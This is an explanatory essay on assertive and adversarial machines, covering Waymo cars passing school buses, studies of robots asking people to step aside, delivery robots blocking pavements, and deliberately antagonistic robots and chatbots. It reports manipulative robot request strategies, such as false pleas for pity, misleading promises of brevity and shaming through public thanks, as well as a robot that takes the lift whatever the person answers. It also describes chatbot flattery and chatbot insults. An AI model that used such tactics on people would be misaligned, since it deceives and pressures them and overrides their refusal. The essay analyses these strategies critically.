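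A rule meant to make a Waymo car give way led it to defer to the wrong party and drive past a school bus that was loading children. This was a malfunction, since nobody at Waymo intended it, but a company less worried about its cars blocking traffic might have been slower to write a rule that could override a stop. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It updated 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025 and later declared a recall. It refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

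The incidents continued, and at least one had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. Its system then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

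In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

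Both statements could be true even if the update helped. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards was much longer and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if each mile had become safer. Judging whether the update helped would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. But merely reducing illegal passes is not good enough when the person at risk is a six-year-old who expects traffic to stop.

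### What the crash figures show about assertiveness

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, according to the company's data page. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

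Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in a small sample from Austin the cars did slightly worse than people (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026).

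But the institute's data end in December 2024, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, so they describe Waymos when they still drove politely. They are useful mainly for testing whether that politeness was dangerous. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, whereas unexpected braking by timid cars should have made such collisions more common. Ludwick may be right that passive cars disrupt traffic, but these figures give no sign that such cars caused crashes.

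Comparing two versions of Waymo's own data comes closer to testing the assertive style. An earlier version of Waymo's page, covering 170 million miles to December 2025, implies about five crashes that injured pedestrians. The total had reached seven by June 2026, so about two happened in the next 101 million miles, compared with about three expected at the earlier rate. Injury crashes of all kinds did not become more frequent either. A large increase in harm to pedestrians would probably have shown up in these figures.

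A moderate increase might not show up in the crash count. If the true rate had risen by half, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing two or fewer such crashes. The dividing line is also in the wrong place, because people had noticed the new driving style by September 2025. Waymo also made other changes to its software and service areas at the same time.

The comparison with human drivers can't isolate the effect of assertiveness either. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a driverless car could become noticeably more assertive and still be far safer than that average. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

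The main limitation of these figures is that they count only crashes, while most of what people dislike about an assertive car happens without one. Waymo excludes incidents in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also exclude them. The comparison would therefore omit a pedestrian who jumped back from a Waymo and broke a wrist on the kerb. It also omits Schreiber's surprise at the crossing and every case in which a car passed a school bus without hitting a child.

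Waymo's cars record the distances and speeds that would fill this gap. The company could publish, for each software release, how often a car came within a metre of a pedestrian, how often it moved off while someone was still on the crossing, and how often a person had to stop or step back to let it pass.

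## Service robots that tell people to move

A driverless car signals to pedestrians mostly by how it moves, but a cleaning robot in a railway station can also ask people in its way to step aside. If it only waits silently, it gets stuck, which is known as the freezing robot problem, and can clean only when the hall is almost empty.

Pushing forward silently doesn't work well either. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a small robot tried to claim the right of way at a doorway by its movements alone. People let it pass only about half the time. They mainly wanted to get through quickly themselves, and some would have liked the robot to say something.

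Franziska Babel has since led a series of studies on what such a robot should say. She and her colleagues define assertiveness as pressing one's interests confidently and cooperatively, without threats, but they also tested threats because they expected them to be effective.

### Fifteen strategies

The 2021 study consisted of two online experiments with fifteen strategies each. The researchers sorted the strategies by how they expected people to take them:

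- **Positive:** a polite appeal, thanks, an apology, a joke or a plea for sympathy.
- **Neutral:** explaining the task, pointing out its benefit to the person, or simply waiting.
- **Negative:** a command, a threat, repeating a demand three times, driving up close, or moving until the robot touched the person's luggage (at home, until it was five centimetres from their feet).

In the first experiment, 61 people, most of them students, watched short videos of a large industrial cleaning machine, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner, the humanoid robot Pepper and a human cleaner. They then imagined putting luggage into station lockers while one of these cleaners needed to get past. After reading what the cleaner did or said, they chose to move at once, move, finish their own task first or not move at all. The first two answers counted as compliance. In the second experiment, 93 people imagined preparing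 for a party in their kitchen when a robot, a member of the household or a domestic help wanted to vacuum the floor.

The negative strategies were unpopular and, in both settings, less effective than the positive ones. Babel and her co-authors had expected them to be unpopular but effective. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the type of strategy, after setting aside stable differences between people. By a common rule of thumb, 0.14 is large.

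| Outcome | Station | Home | Result for negative strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.08 | 0.23 | lower |
| Acceptance | 0.68 | 0.33 | lower |
| Trust | 0.61 | 0.27 | lower |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.28 | higher |

These values follow from the F statistic, which compares the variation between types of strategy with the variation left over. With d₁ and d₂ as its two degrees of freedom,

η² = F·d₁ / (F·d₁ + d₂)

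For compliance at the station, F was 4.7 with 2 and 114 degrees of freedom, so η² = 9.4 / 123.4, or about 0.08. The robot's manner had a very large effect on how people at the station felt about it, but only a modest effect on whether they said they would move.

Commands and threats also produced reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom feels limited. At home, about a third of the people who read a command or a threat said they would not move, and nine participants said they would switch the robot off in response to a negative strategy. Outright refusal was rarer at the station, at about a tenth for the threat and the repeated demand. These two strategies also caused some of the greatest fear in both settings.

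In the home experiment's neutral explanation, the robot said that if it couldn't vacuum now, there would be no clean kitchen for the party. In the threat, it said it would go on strike if the person did not leave. The kitchen would stay dirty in both cases, but the threat presented this as a punishment. People seem to have objected to the punishment, since they found the explanation about as acceptable as the robot merely saying that it wanted to continue and then waiting.

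People's judgments also depended on who was speaking. At the station, they found a threat more acceptable from the human cleaner than from any robot, though they were more willing to let the small Roomba drive up to them or touch their luggage. At home, they accepted threats, jokes and pleas only from a member of the household. They judged the domestic help much as they judged the robots, so social rank may matter more here than being human.

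The ranking of individual strategies is less reliable than the comparison of the three types, because each participant read only five strategies and only 20 to 30 people judged each strategy. The paper also contradicts itself about the joke at the station, which it describes as neither effective nor accepted but later recommends.

### Asking again

People usually ask politely first and become firmer only if nothing happens. Babel's group tried this with a robot in virtual reality, with 57 participants, mostly psychology students. Each participant was sorting dishes in a virtual kitchen when a humanoid robot came in, said it would like to continue cleaning, and made a request. If the person was still in the way ten seconds later, it made another. The requests combined an appeal, a benefit and a command in six orders, and a control group heard only the opening statement. The researchers recorded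 whether people stepped aside, which is better evidence than what people say they would do.

Compliance was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent, and the six sequences did not differ significantly. In the first encounter, people rated sequences that began with an appeal or a benefit as more acceptable (Cohen's d = 0.99) and more trustworthy (d = 1.15) than those that began with a command. By the second encounter these differences had disappeared.

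The experiment was too small to establish that a polite robot gets people to move as often as a less polite one. Each group had about eight people. If four people in one group moved and six in another, that would be a difference of 25 percentage points, and it could easily be chance. The experiment was also too small to show whether it helps for the robot to become firmer. An appeal followed by a command got somewhat more people to move than the opening statement alone, but the difference was not reliable.

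Repeated encounters matter because a household robot will make the same request every week. In *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022), 103 people met a household robot six times over two online sessions. The robot appealed, commanded or played down its request, and either thanked people who complied or didn't. Playing down the request and then saying thank you worked best, and people came to trust the robot more over time. This combination was also the only approach with which they said they would comply about as readily as with a member of their household. But promising to be quick would be a lie if the robot then took half an hour, and the strategy would probably stop working after many such lies.

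### A robot that takes the lift anyway

In all of these experiments, the person could stay where they were. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, tested what happens when the robot may not accept a refusal. They showed 335 people first-person videos of a humanoid delivery robot arriving at a lift too small for both the robot and the viewer. Participants had to imagine that they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. Anyone who ended up behind the robot had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

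Before each encounter, participants read a short text saying either that the robot would give priority to people or that it behaved dominantly and would not always do so. In the first encounter, the robot said nothing. In the next, it either appealed ("Would you please let me go first?") or commanded ("Let me go first!"), and added that it urgently had to deliver food before it got cold. Participants then stated whether they would let it go first. Only afterwards, they saw the robot enter the lift or wait for the next one, regardless of their answer.

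The table gives the percentage of people who said they would let the robot go first. The figures in brackets are for the same people in the earlier encounter without a request.

| What people expected | What the robot did | Appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would wait | Waited | 68 (38) | 50 (34) |
| It would wait | Went first | 62 (34) | 56 (34) |
| It would go first | Went first | 83 (48) | 65 (40) |

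The robot clearly did better when it spoke, though the order may explain part of the increase, since the silent encounter always came first. Babel and colleagues compared the appeal with the command separately in each row, found no significant difference and concluded that the appeal was not more effective. That is probably too cautious, because the appeal did better in all three rows, averaging 71 per cent against 57. With more than 50 people in each group, chance alone would seldom produce such a gap. The people who heard the appeal had been slightly more obliging from the start (40 per cent against 36), but that explains only a small part of the gap.

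The appeal also made the robot more acceptable and provoked less reactance than the command, but these effects were much smaller than in 2021. By the formula above, the choice between appeal and command explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in acceptance and 4 per cent in reactance. One likely reason for the smaller effects is that each person at the lift heard only one kind of request, followed by the same explanation, whereas the earlier participants read friendly and hostile requests one after another. Direct comparison tends to make differences seem larger, and few people hear both kinds of request together in real life.

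The study's most striking result, 83 per cent, comes from people who had read that the robot was dominant and had already seen it take the lift once. Babel and her colleagues interpret this to mean that robots would be more effective if people expected them to be assertive, and they suggest that society may need to rethink the low status of service robots. Another explanation is that these people were resigned, since someone who expects the robot to go first anyway loses nothing by letting it.

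Politeness made almost no difference to people who refused to let the robot go first and were then ignored. In the groups that expected the robot to wait and then saw it go first, those who had wanted the lift for themselves had an average reactance score of 5.6 after an appeal and 5.5 after a command. Among those who had let the robot go, the scores were 2.4 and 3.1. Politeness may have made so little difference to those who refused because a request that does not allow for a "no" amounts to a command.

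### Asking before coming close

Sometimes a robot has to enter a person's personal space to do its job but does not need the person to move. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) studied this in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, using a real robot and 20 people at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Each participant sat at a small table doing a join-the-dots puzzle. Red tape about a metre away marked a comfort zone that the researchers had said no robot should cross. The robot, Pepper, which the experimenter secretly controlled, then approached to "scan" the puzzle and ended up half a metre from the person.

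Every participant experienced four versions. In two, the robot asked permission to cross the line, and in the other two it just crossed. In one version of each pair, it also explained why it had to come closer. People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked (F = 23.84, with 1 and 19 degrees of freedom), but the explanation made no measurable difference. The paper gives a partial eta squared of 0.24 for the effect of asking. The usual formula gives 0.56 for that F value, so the printed figure is probably a different measure of effect size, though both values indicate a large effect.

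In interviews, participants spoke of consent, control and respect for boundaries. One was so offended when the robot crossed the line and then explained itself that he hesitated to show it his puzzle. Some heard a "sassy" tone when the robot did not ask permission, although the only difference was a slight change in wording. Several said an explanation would have helped if the robot had given it before crossing. The robot that crossed without permission gave its reasons only afterwards, so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless.

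The experiment may also make asking look more valuable than it is. The researchers had declared the line off limits, so a robot that crossed it without permission broke an explicit rule as well as coming close. People might mind less in a corridor without a line of red tape. Even so, of the methods in these studies, asking and waiting for the answer comes closest to obtaining consent.

### Moving aside is not agreeing

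Most of this research measures compliance, but people comply for many reasons. One woman in the virtual kitchen said she moved because the robot would otherwise have kept pestering her. Among participants there, 61 per cent considered their own task more important than the robot's and only 12 per cent thought the robot's was more important, so some of those who stepped aside presumably moved against their own judgement.

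The station experiment shows the gap more clearly. Whether people said they would move was unrelated to how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour, but strongly related to how much power they thought the robot had (the correlation was 0.61 with negative strategies). This is partly circular, because one of the questions about power was who had asserted themselves, and somebody who has just decided to move will naturally name the robot. But the correlation was negative at home, so circularity can't fully explain the station result. Babel and colleagues suggest that people in public may give way without approving because they feel weaker and feel that others are watching.

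Some effective strategies exploit this. In one, the robot told people that if they moved, it would thank them aloud and those nearby would notice. About 86 per cent said they would comply, roughly as many as with an apology. But those nearby would also notice a refusal. Babel and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame. Public thanks would be hard to reconcile with that.

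The plea for sympathy is also objectionable because the robot called itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", which invites pity for a hardship it almost certainly doesn't suffer. A useful test for manipulation is whether a request would still work on someone who understood how it worked. An honest explanation passes because it is still true when people know the robot is giving it to get past them. The plea fails, and so does "it will not take long" when the robot has no estimate of how long it will take.

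A very high compliance rate may therefore be a warning sign. The virtual kitchen paper calls it undesirable for 90 to 100 per cent of people to obey a household robot when there is no emergency. It compares its results with older experiments on requests between people, in which about 70 per cent complied with a polite request and 31 per cent with a command.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to real robots. A video can't convey the weight of a cleaning machine rolling towards someone's ankles, so online studies may understate fear. They may also overstate helpfulness, because agreeing to step aside in a questionnaire takes no effort. The 30-second wait at the lift was a sensible attempt to correct for this. Different methods found that people dislike commands and resent a robot that doesn't wait for an answer, so these results are the most convincing. The studies provide much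 weaker evidence of how many people would move.

### When the robot is the obstacle

On pavements, people often need the robot to move. Delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries past bystanders who mostly get nothing from the delivery. A five-day study on the Northern Arizona University campus in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, plus 60 encounters of moderate risk, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options. The robots caused the problem in most cases. Without the number of harmless encounters, these counts don't give a rate per encounter.

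A robot can put people at risk by standing still. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh crossed a busy junction and found a delivery robot blocking her way onto the pavement, which left her stuck in the street. A stopped robot is a nuisance to pedestrians who can step over a kerb, but it can block the way for someone who needs the ramp. Designers who treat stopping as the safe response to any uncertainty are assuming that everyone can go round.

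In September 2025 a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided with Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), he said the robot blocked him wherever he moved and then cut across the pavement in front of him. The movements seemed intentional to him, but they may have been a failed attempt to give way. Two people who meet in a corridor often dodge to the same side several times, and a robot that keeps recalculating its route can do the same. Serve replied that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely. Some people online accused Chaney of staging the collision, and he received death threats.

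Chicago has had the most visible dispute. According to the news site MyJoyOnline, a resident named John Roberts liked the robots until he and his family had to dodge one on a walk, and he objected to having to make way on the one strip reserved for walking. By March 2026 the city had created a separate category for complaints about the robots, and more than 3,600 people had signed a petition to ban them, according to Popular Science. The magazine also reported that the alderman Daniel La Spata had temporarily banned two companies from his ward. But according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026), he left the existing service in place and only refused expansion, after a public meeting and a survey. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows a runner's video from that September of several robots from the company Coco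 blocking a pavement.

Giving these robots a voice would not solve the problem. Almost all of the strategies in Babel's studies are spoken, and some pedestrians can't hear them. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, described stopping in front of a delivery robot in Mountain View, California, because she wondered how such machines would react to disabled pedestrians, and her guide dog tensed. A polite spoken request would not have helped her, and a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement may be unable to move aside.

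In 2021, Babel and her co-authors recommended that before a robot tells a person to move, it check whether the person has the space, time and physical ability to comply. But a camera can't reliably detect who is unable to stand for long or is slow to turn, so a robot that needs this information before it speaks should usually find another route.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coco shares its robots' data on obstacles with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The data could warn users about a fallen scooter or a construction site. This benefits people who gain little else from the robots, but it doesn't clear a blocked ramp.

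### Whose turn is it?

The best argument for assertive robots is that shared spaces need some way of taking turns. Robots need one even among themselves. KIRO 7's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes a woman in Miami who watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out. When a delivery robot keeps giving way at a lift, someone waits longer for the delivery, which might be medicine. The clearest case is the hospital robot with the emergency drug, because almost anyone would agree to stand aside for it.

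Babel and colleagues go further and ask whether robots should have certain rights to priority when they do human jobs or act as proxies for people. They also worry that treating robots as inferior could escalate into bullying. In Philadelphia in March 2026, one pedestrian sat on a delivery robot and somebody else kicked one over, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But nothing suggests that people would treat a more assertive robot better, and given how they react to commands, they might kick it more often.

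One argument against assertive robots is that a machine has no claim of its own, since it doesn't get tired while it waits or lose wages when it is late. Even Burk Chun, co-founder of the delivery company Serve, told Fortune (2025), "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do". She wants engineers to put human comfort before the robot's efficiency, because far more people will walk past a robot than receive a delivery from it.

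These two arguments are compatible if the claim belongs to the person the robot serves. The robot can then pass on that person's claim but can't add to it. A robot delivering urgent medicine can reasonably ask a healthy adult to wait 30 seconds. A robot delivering a burger that is getting cold can ask for much less, and for nothing if the other person has trouble standing. In a home, the owner can decide how insistent a robot vacuum cleaner may be and can switch it off, but guests and children have no such say.

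Treating robots as full stand-ins for people, each with the same right to a turn as a pedestrian, would also give the most pavement space to the company with the largest fleet. Someone who queues for a lift gives up their own time, which limits how many queues they can join. A company can send ten robots at once, and their waiting takes up nobody's time.

Claims of urgency need a limit for the same reason. The robot at the lift said that its delivery was urgent, and every delivery company has an incentive to make its robots say so. Drivers pull over for an ambulance's siren because the law restricts who may use one. If delivery vans had sirens too, drivers would soon stop pulling over. Similarly, people will continue to make way for a robot that says its delivery is urgent only if someone other than the delivery company decides when it may say so.

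## Machines that obstruct or provoke willing users

People seek out opponents, strict teachers and frightening rides, and some designers have built machines for these roles. Unlike people who have to step round a delivery robot, the users of these machines agree to some deliberate discomfort, or to an adversarial interaction, in which the machine works against what they are trying to do.

### A desk that moves the paper

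*Adversarial Robots as Creative Collaborators* (Lee and Ju, 2024) describes UnsTable, a desk that moves while someone is drawing on it. The desk is a robot vacuum cleaner with a wooden platform on top, and stands on an ordinary table. The artist draws on paper clipped to the platform while an operator drives the desk back and forth or turns it by remote control. Most robots for artists help them carry out an idea, but Lee and Ju wanted to see whether a robot could help by disrupting one, as some artists do for themselves with games or with cards containing odd suggestions.

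Twelve people first tried the desk informally and made 17 drawings. One person drew a tractor and an oddly shaped cow, then filled the next sheet with loose abstract shapes. A student turned the accidental marks into a story about two battling birds. Another held the pencil still and let the desk do the drawing.

Seven people then took part in a more consistent pilot study. The operator was supposed to move the desk whenever someone began a new line or stayed in one area for three seconds. This was too hard to do reliably, so the operator moved it on a three-second timer instead. The desk therefore interfered with the drawing but didn't respond to what the person drew.

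Five of the seven participants said they had changed their drawing at least a little. On five-point scales, enjoyment averaged 4.3 and frustration 2.57. Three people called the robot a collaborator, two a tool and two an obstacle. All seven finished their drawings, though two had wanted to stop at some point out of frustration. The standard deviation for enjoyment was 0.5, which with seven whole-number ratings is possible only if nobody answered below 4. The two who had wanted to stop therefore rated their enjoyment at least 4, which makes it hard to say whether the robot should have stopped for them.

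Lee and Ju warn that these findings are preliminary and don't show that UnsTable works. Most participants were design students, and some knew about the operator. The pilot group had also read that the desk moves "to make suggestions", which encouraged them to see it as a collaborator. Most importantly, a changed drawing isn't necessarily a better one. Testing for improvement would require comparing the drawings with ones made at a desk that stays still, using judges who don't know which desk each drawing was made at.

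### A robot that fences

A fencing robot comes closer to a true adversary because it responds to what the player does. *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (Yang, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a game against a PR2, an adult-sized robot holding a polystyrene bat. In each 20-second game, the player tries to hold their own bat inside an invisible sphere between them and the robot, which only defends. The player earns a point for each hundredth of a second the bat is inside the sphere and loses ten for touching the robot's bat there.

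The robot learned in simulation, where one copy of it attacked and another defended. If S is the attacker's score, μ the attacker's strategy and ν the defender's, the defender's aim is

min over ν of max over μ of E[S(μ, ν)]

The goal is the defence that keeps the average score lowest against the best possible attack. The program approximated this by training the two copies in turn. In the first phase, each copy practised against the latest version of the other and received extra rewards that helped it learn to move. In the second phase, only the score counted, and each copy practised against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent.

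The random choice prevents the training from going in circles. Someone who always learns to beat the opponent's latest move in rock, paper, scissors will go from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper without improving. The researchers ran the second phase six times, and it produced different styles each time. They picked the three most distinct defenders and added the cruder one from the first phase.

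Sixteen people played five games against each of these four defenders. Fourteen agreed that such games were entertaining, and 13 that a competitive exercise robot would be desirable. In 92.6 per cent of the games, players' peak heart rate exceeded their average walking rate, although they had to keep their feet planted. That comparison is biased in the robot's favour, because a peak is always higher than an average over the same period. More convincingly, the peak was at least 20 per cent above the walking rate in 29 per cent of the games. Some of the increase was emotional, since players more often described the games with higher heart rates as frustrating or intimidating.

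Yang and colleagues conclude that the robot is better at motivating people who exercise little. Five of the seven people who exercised for less than three hours a week said it would make them exercise more, compared with four of the nine more active people. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody checked whether any of them later exercised more, and each had played for less than seven minutes in total.

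Ten of the same people returned for a second study. They played ten games against one of the trained defenders and ten against a robot that followed a simple rule, placing its bat between the target and the nearest part of the player's bat. Players' scores rose by about 30 points per game against the rule-following robot and 16 against the trained one. Seven of the ten considered the trained robot more intelligent, but they rated both equally entertaining (3.9 out of 5).

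The researchers count it as a success that the trained robot made it harder for players to improve, which suits an opponent but may not suit a trainer. Over ten games, players gained roughly 270 points against the simple robot and 140 against the trained one, so someone who wanted to get better at fencing might have done well to choose the simple one.

The robot was adversarial without being very dangerous. Players stood behind a safety line, the bats were light, the robot's base did not move, and the researchers limited the controller's output to prevent injury. They gave up only one property of a benign robot, which is that it gives way to people.

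### Stronger opponents

Sports robots have since become much better. In April 2025 Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony, could beat elite players but not professionals. Between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven ranked professionals under official rules, including the world number 26, Miyuu Kihara, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Table tennis suits a powerful robot because only the ball needs to reach the opponent. But most players need a robot that loses fairly often. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people competing with a robot for money were slightly discouraged when it performed well.

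Boxing robots are less suitable as sparring partners for people because they may learn to win by toppling their opponents. *X-Box* (2026) describes a method of teaching humanoids to box each other by repeatedly training a new fighter to beat the existing ones, then adding it to the collection. Its fighters won 97.62 per cent of 16,384 bouts against RoboStriker, the previous best system, mostly because the opponent fell or left the ring. In November 2026 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, announced that two of its robots had fought fully autonomously. Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) reports that he also admitted such fights had become less entertaining because the robots now stay on their feet.

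On 18 September 2026, Frankie LaPenna put on a helmet and fought three humanoid robots, one after another, in a cage in San Francisco. The company REK staged the event before a crowd of about 100. A human pilot controlled LaPenna's opponent through a virtual-reality system. The robots knocked him down and drove him into the padded walls, according to International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* (2026). He beat two of the three, according to the Los Angeles Times report quoted in Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026).

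LaPenna injured his hand by punching a metal frame. The limits on how hard a robot may touch a person would not have prevented this, since he threw the punch. A sparring robot therefore needs padding as well as those limits.

California's athletic commission ordered REK to stop. Its letter forbids any unapproved boxing or mixed martial arts contest or exhibition "involving any human". REK argues that state law doesn't cover fights against robots. LaPenna's willingness was not enough for the commission, which regulates fights between people who have all agreed to them.

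### Rude chatbots

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) argue in *Antagonistic AI* that AI companies have confused being good with being agreeable. Companies train chatbots partly on people's immediate reactions to answers, which favours flattery. The researchers ask when it might help users for a system to disagree with them, interrupt them, refuse their requests or insult them.

The three researchers first experimented on themselves. They prompted one chatbot, Debbie Downer, to criticise every idea harshly, and one of them still uses it regularly for brainstorming. Another told a chatbot about a personal difficulty, and it replied flippantly that there were better things to do with one's time. The researcher put the phone down and did something else. An ordinary chatbot had offered a sympathetic list of suggestions, which only prolonged the conversation. But when one of the researchers mentioned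 quitting smoking, a model called it a stupid idea and questioned whether the user was serious.

They then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people, recruited through university mailing lists and their own contacts. Participants described how current AI systems behave, listed the opposite qualities, and considered who might benefit from them. Five teams designed imaginary products. One would intervene sarcastically when a user was about to overspend on food delivery. Another would play hostile relatives so that young people could practise coming out as gay.

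From this, Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of antagonism. A system can compete against the user, attack the user's ideas, or attack the user's character, looks or behaviour. They suggest seven possible benefits:

- building resilience
- releasing pent-up emotion
- entertainment
- personal or collective growth
- self-reflection
- stronger and more varied ideas
- social bonding

These are hypotheses. The workshop collected ideas for products that nobody had built, mostly from people who were enthusiastic about technology, and the paper acknowledges that it has no rigorous evidence of benefit. (The researchers also asked GPT-4 to attack their draft, and a lack of evidence was one of its main criticisms.)

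The benefits also don't all need the same behaviour. Strengthening ideas requires disagreement, which a chatbot can express politely, while practising for a hostile conversation requires hostility. A useful experiment would compare an assistant that agrees with one that disagrees politely and one that disagrees rudely. Without the polite assistant, researchers could not tell whether any improvement came from the criticism or the rudeness. Independent judges would rate the users' finished work, and the researchers would survey users again a few weeks later.

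People in Babel's experiments resisted robots that gave them orders, which is some reason to doubt that rudeness helps. But they had not chosen those robots, and someone who has asked for a harsh critic may feel less urge to resist. Whether they do is the main empirical question about antagonistic AI, and researchers can't settle it with testimonials from its inventors.

Cai and colleagues propose three conditions for responsible use. **Consent** means that users opt in after a thorough briefing, control how harsh the system is, and can leave at any time. **Context** means considering the user's mood and circumstances, since a remark that motivates someone one day may hurt them on another. **Framing** means giving the hostility a purpose or a story, so that the user takes an insult, for example, as coming from a character in a role-play. The paper also recommends that designers try the system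 on themselves first and offer users a chance to talk about the experience afterwards.

### Building up to discomfort

This thinking comes partly from Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues, who worked with artists and ride designers for years. In *Uncomfortable Interactions* (2012), they argue that deliberate discomfort can be used to entertain people, as on a roller coaster; to make them take a dark subject seriously; and to bring them together, as when a family celebrates a child's first frightening ride.

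Two of their examples show how different the discomfort can be. In the ride *Breathless*, people wear gas masks with breathing sensors. A computer pulls a large swing backwards when the controlling person breathes in and forwards when they breathe out. In *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant*, by the art group Blast Theory, participants walk alone through a city while phone calls address them as one of two real members of militant groups, Ulrike Meinhof or Eamon Collins. Benford and colleagues distinguish four kinds of discomfort:

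| Kind | *Breathless* | *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant* |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | A hot, sweaty, smelly mask | Little |
| Cultural | Associations with war | Taking the part of a terrorist |
| Control | A stranger's breathing moves the swing | Obeying instructions by phone |
| Intimacy | Isolation inside the mask, in front of an onlooker | A private interview with a stranger |

The swing's length gave it a natural period of five seconds, matching a calm 12 breaths a minute. A simple pendulum with period T has a length of g(T/2π)², which is about 6.2 metres in this case. Riders can go higher only by breathing in time with the swing. Once they control it themselves, a rider who panics and breathes faster will fall out of rhythm and get less of a push, so the machine partly adjusts to fear without having to detect it.

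Discomfort should occupy only a small part of such an experience. Benford and colleagues borrow a five-act structure from drama. In *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant*, a serious briefing sets the tone (exposition), and phone calls build suspense during the walk (rising action). In an interview, a performer then asks whether the participant could imagine fighting if people were killing their neighbours (climax). Afterwards the tension eases (falling action), and participants can reflect (dénouement). The climax must be short and its effects pass quickly. On a roller coaster, for example, the first drop takes seconds after perhaps an hour of queuing, and lingering nausea is a fault in the ride.

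By this standard, Debbie Downer has no structure, because it is equally harsh from start to finish. That may be fine for a tool someone opens for ten minutes to test an idea, but it would be worrying in a companion someone talks to all day.

### Agreeing to a surprise

Consent separates these machines from abusive ones, but it must be valid even when the user doesn't know what is coming. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies the law of consent to robots. Actual consent is a person's own willingness. Apparent consent is a reasonable but mistaken belief that the person is willing, and presumed consent is a reasonable belief that they would agree if asked. A designer who shocks people without warning because most would probably enjoy it can claim at most presumed consent, which normally covers only emergencies and minor, customary contact.

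A person can consent to a surprise by agreeing to its kind and its limits. Passengers on a ghost train don't know when a skeleton will drop from the ceiling, but they know that something will and that it won't injure them. Benford and colleagues describe this as a contract, often unwritten, that the advertising, the ticket and the venue establish. They would rather people overestimate how bad the experience will be than underestimate it.

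So designers may hide the timing and form of a surprise, but should disclose the worst that can happen, who will be watching and how to leave. UnsTable's operator, for example, didn't have to announce the next turn. *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant* is more doubtful, because participants presumably realised that a stranger might have watched their interview only when they could watch the next one through a one-way mirror. Combover Jo had the same fault, because its control room was hidden.

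Benford and colleagues don't want to rely on consent alone, so they also ask whether participants would still have chosen to take part, knowing what they know afterwards. This is a good way to test a design but a poor way to decide how to treat a particular person. Those who left early may not be there to answer, and those who stayed may want to believe it was worthwhile. The two people UnsTable frustrated were apparently glad in the end, but the next person who wants to stop may not be.

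### When "stop" is part of the game

Sarathy and colleagues point out that people can withdraw consent at any time. Benford and colleagues allow an exception for rides that can't stop halfway, provided they are short and well regulated. This exception doesn't apply to a chatbot or a fencing robot, because either can stop partway through.

People should also be able to withdraw without penalty. Participants in *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant* could leave at several points, but those who declined the final interview got a call saying this was disappointing. The call suits the drama, but it penalises people for using their right to leave. Friends can exert the same pressure, especially on a nervous member of a group who doesn't want to spoil the thrill for the others.

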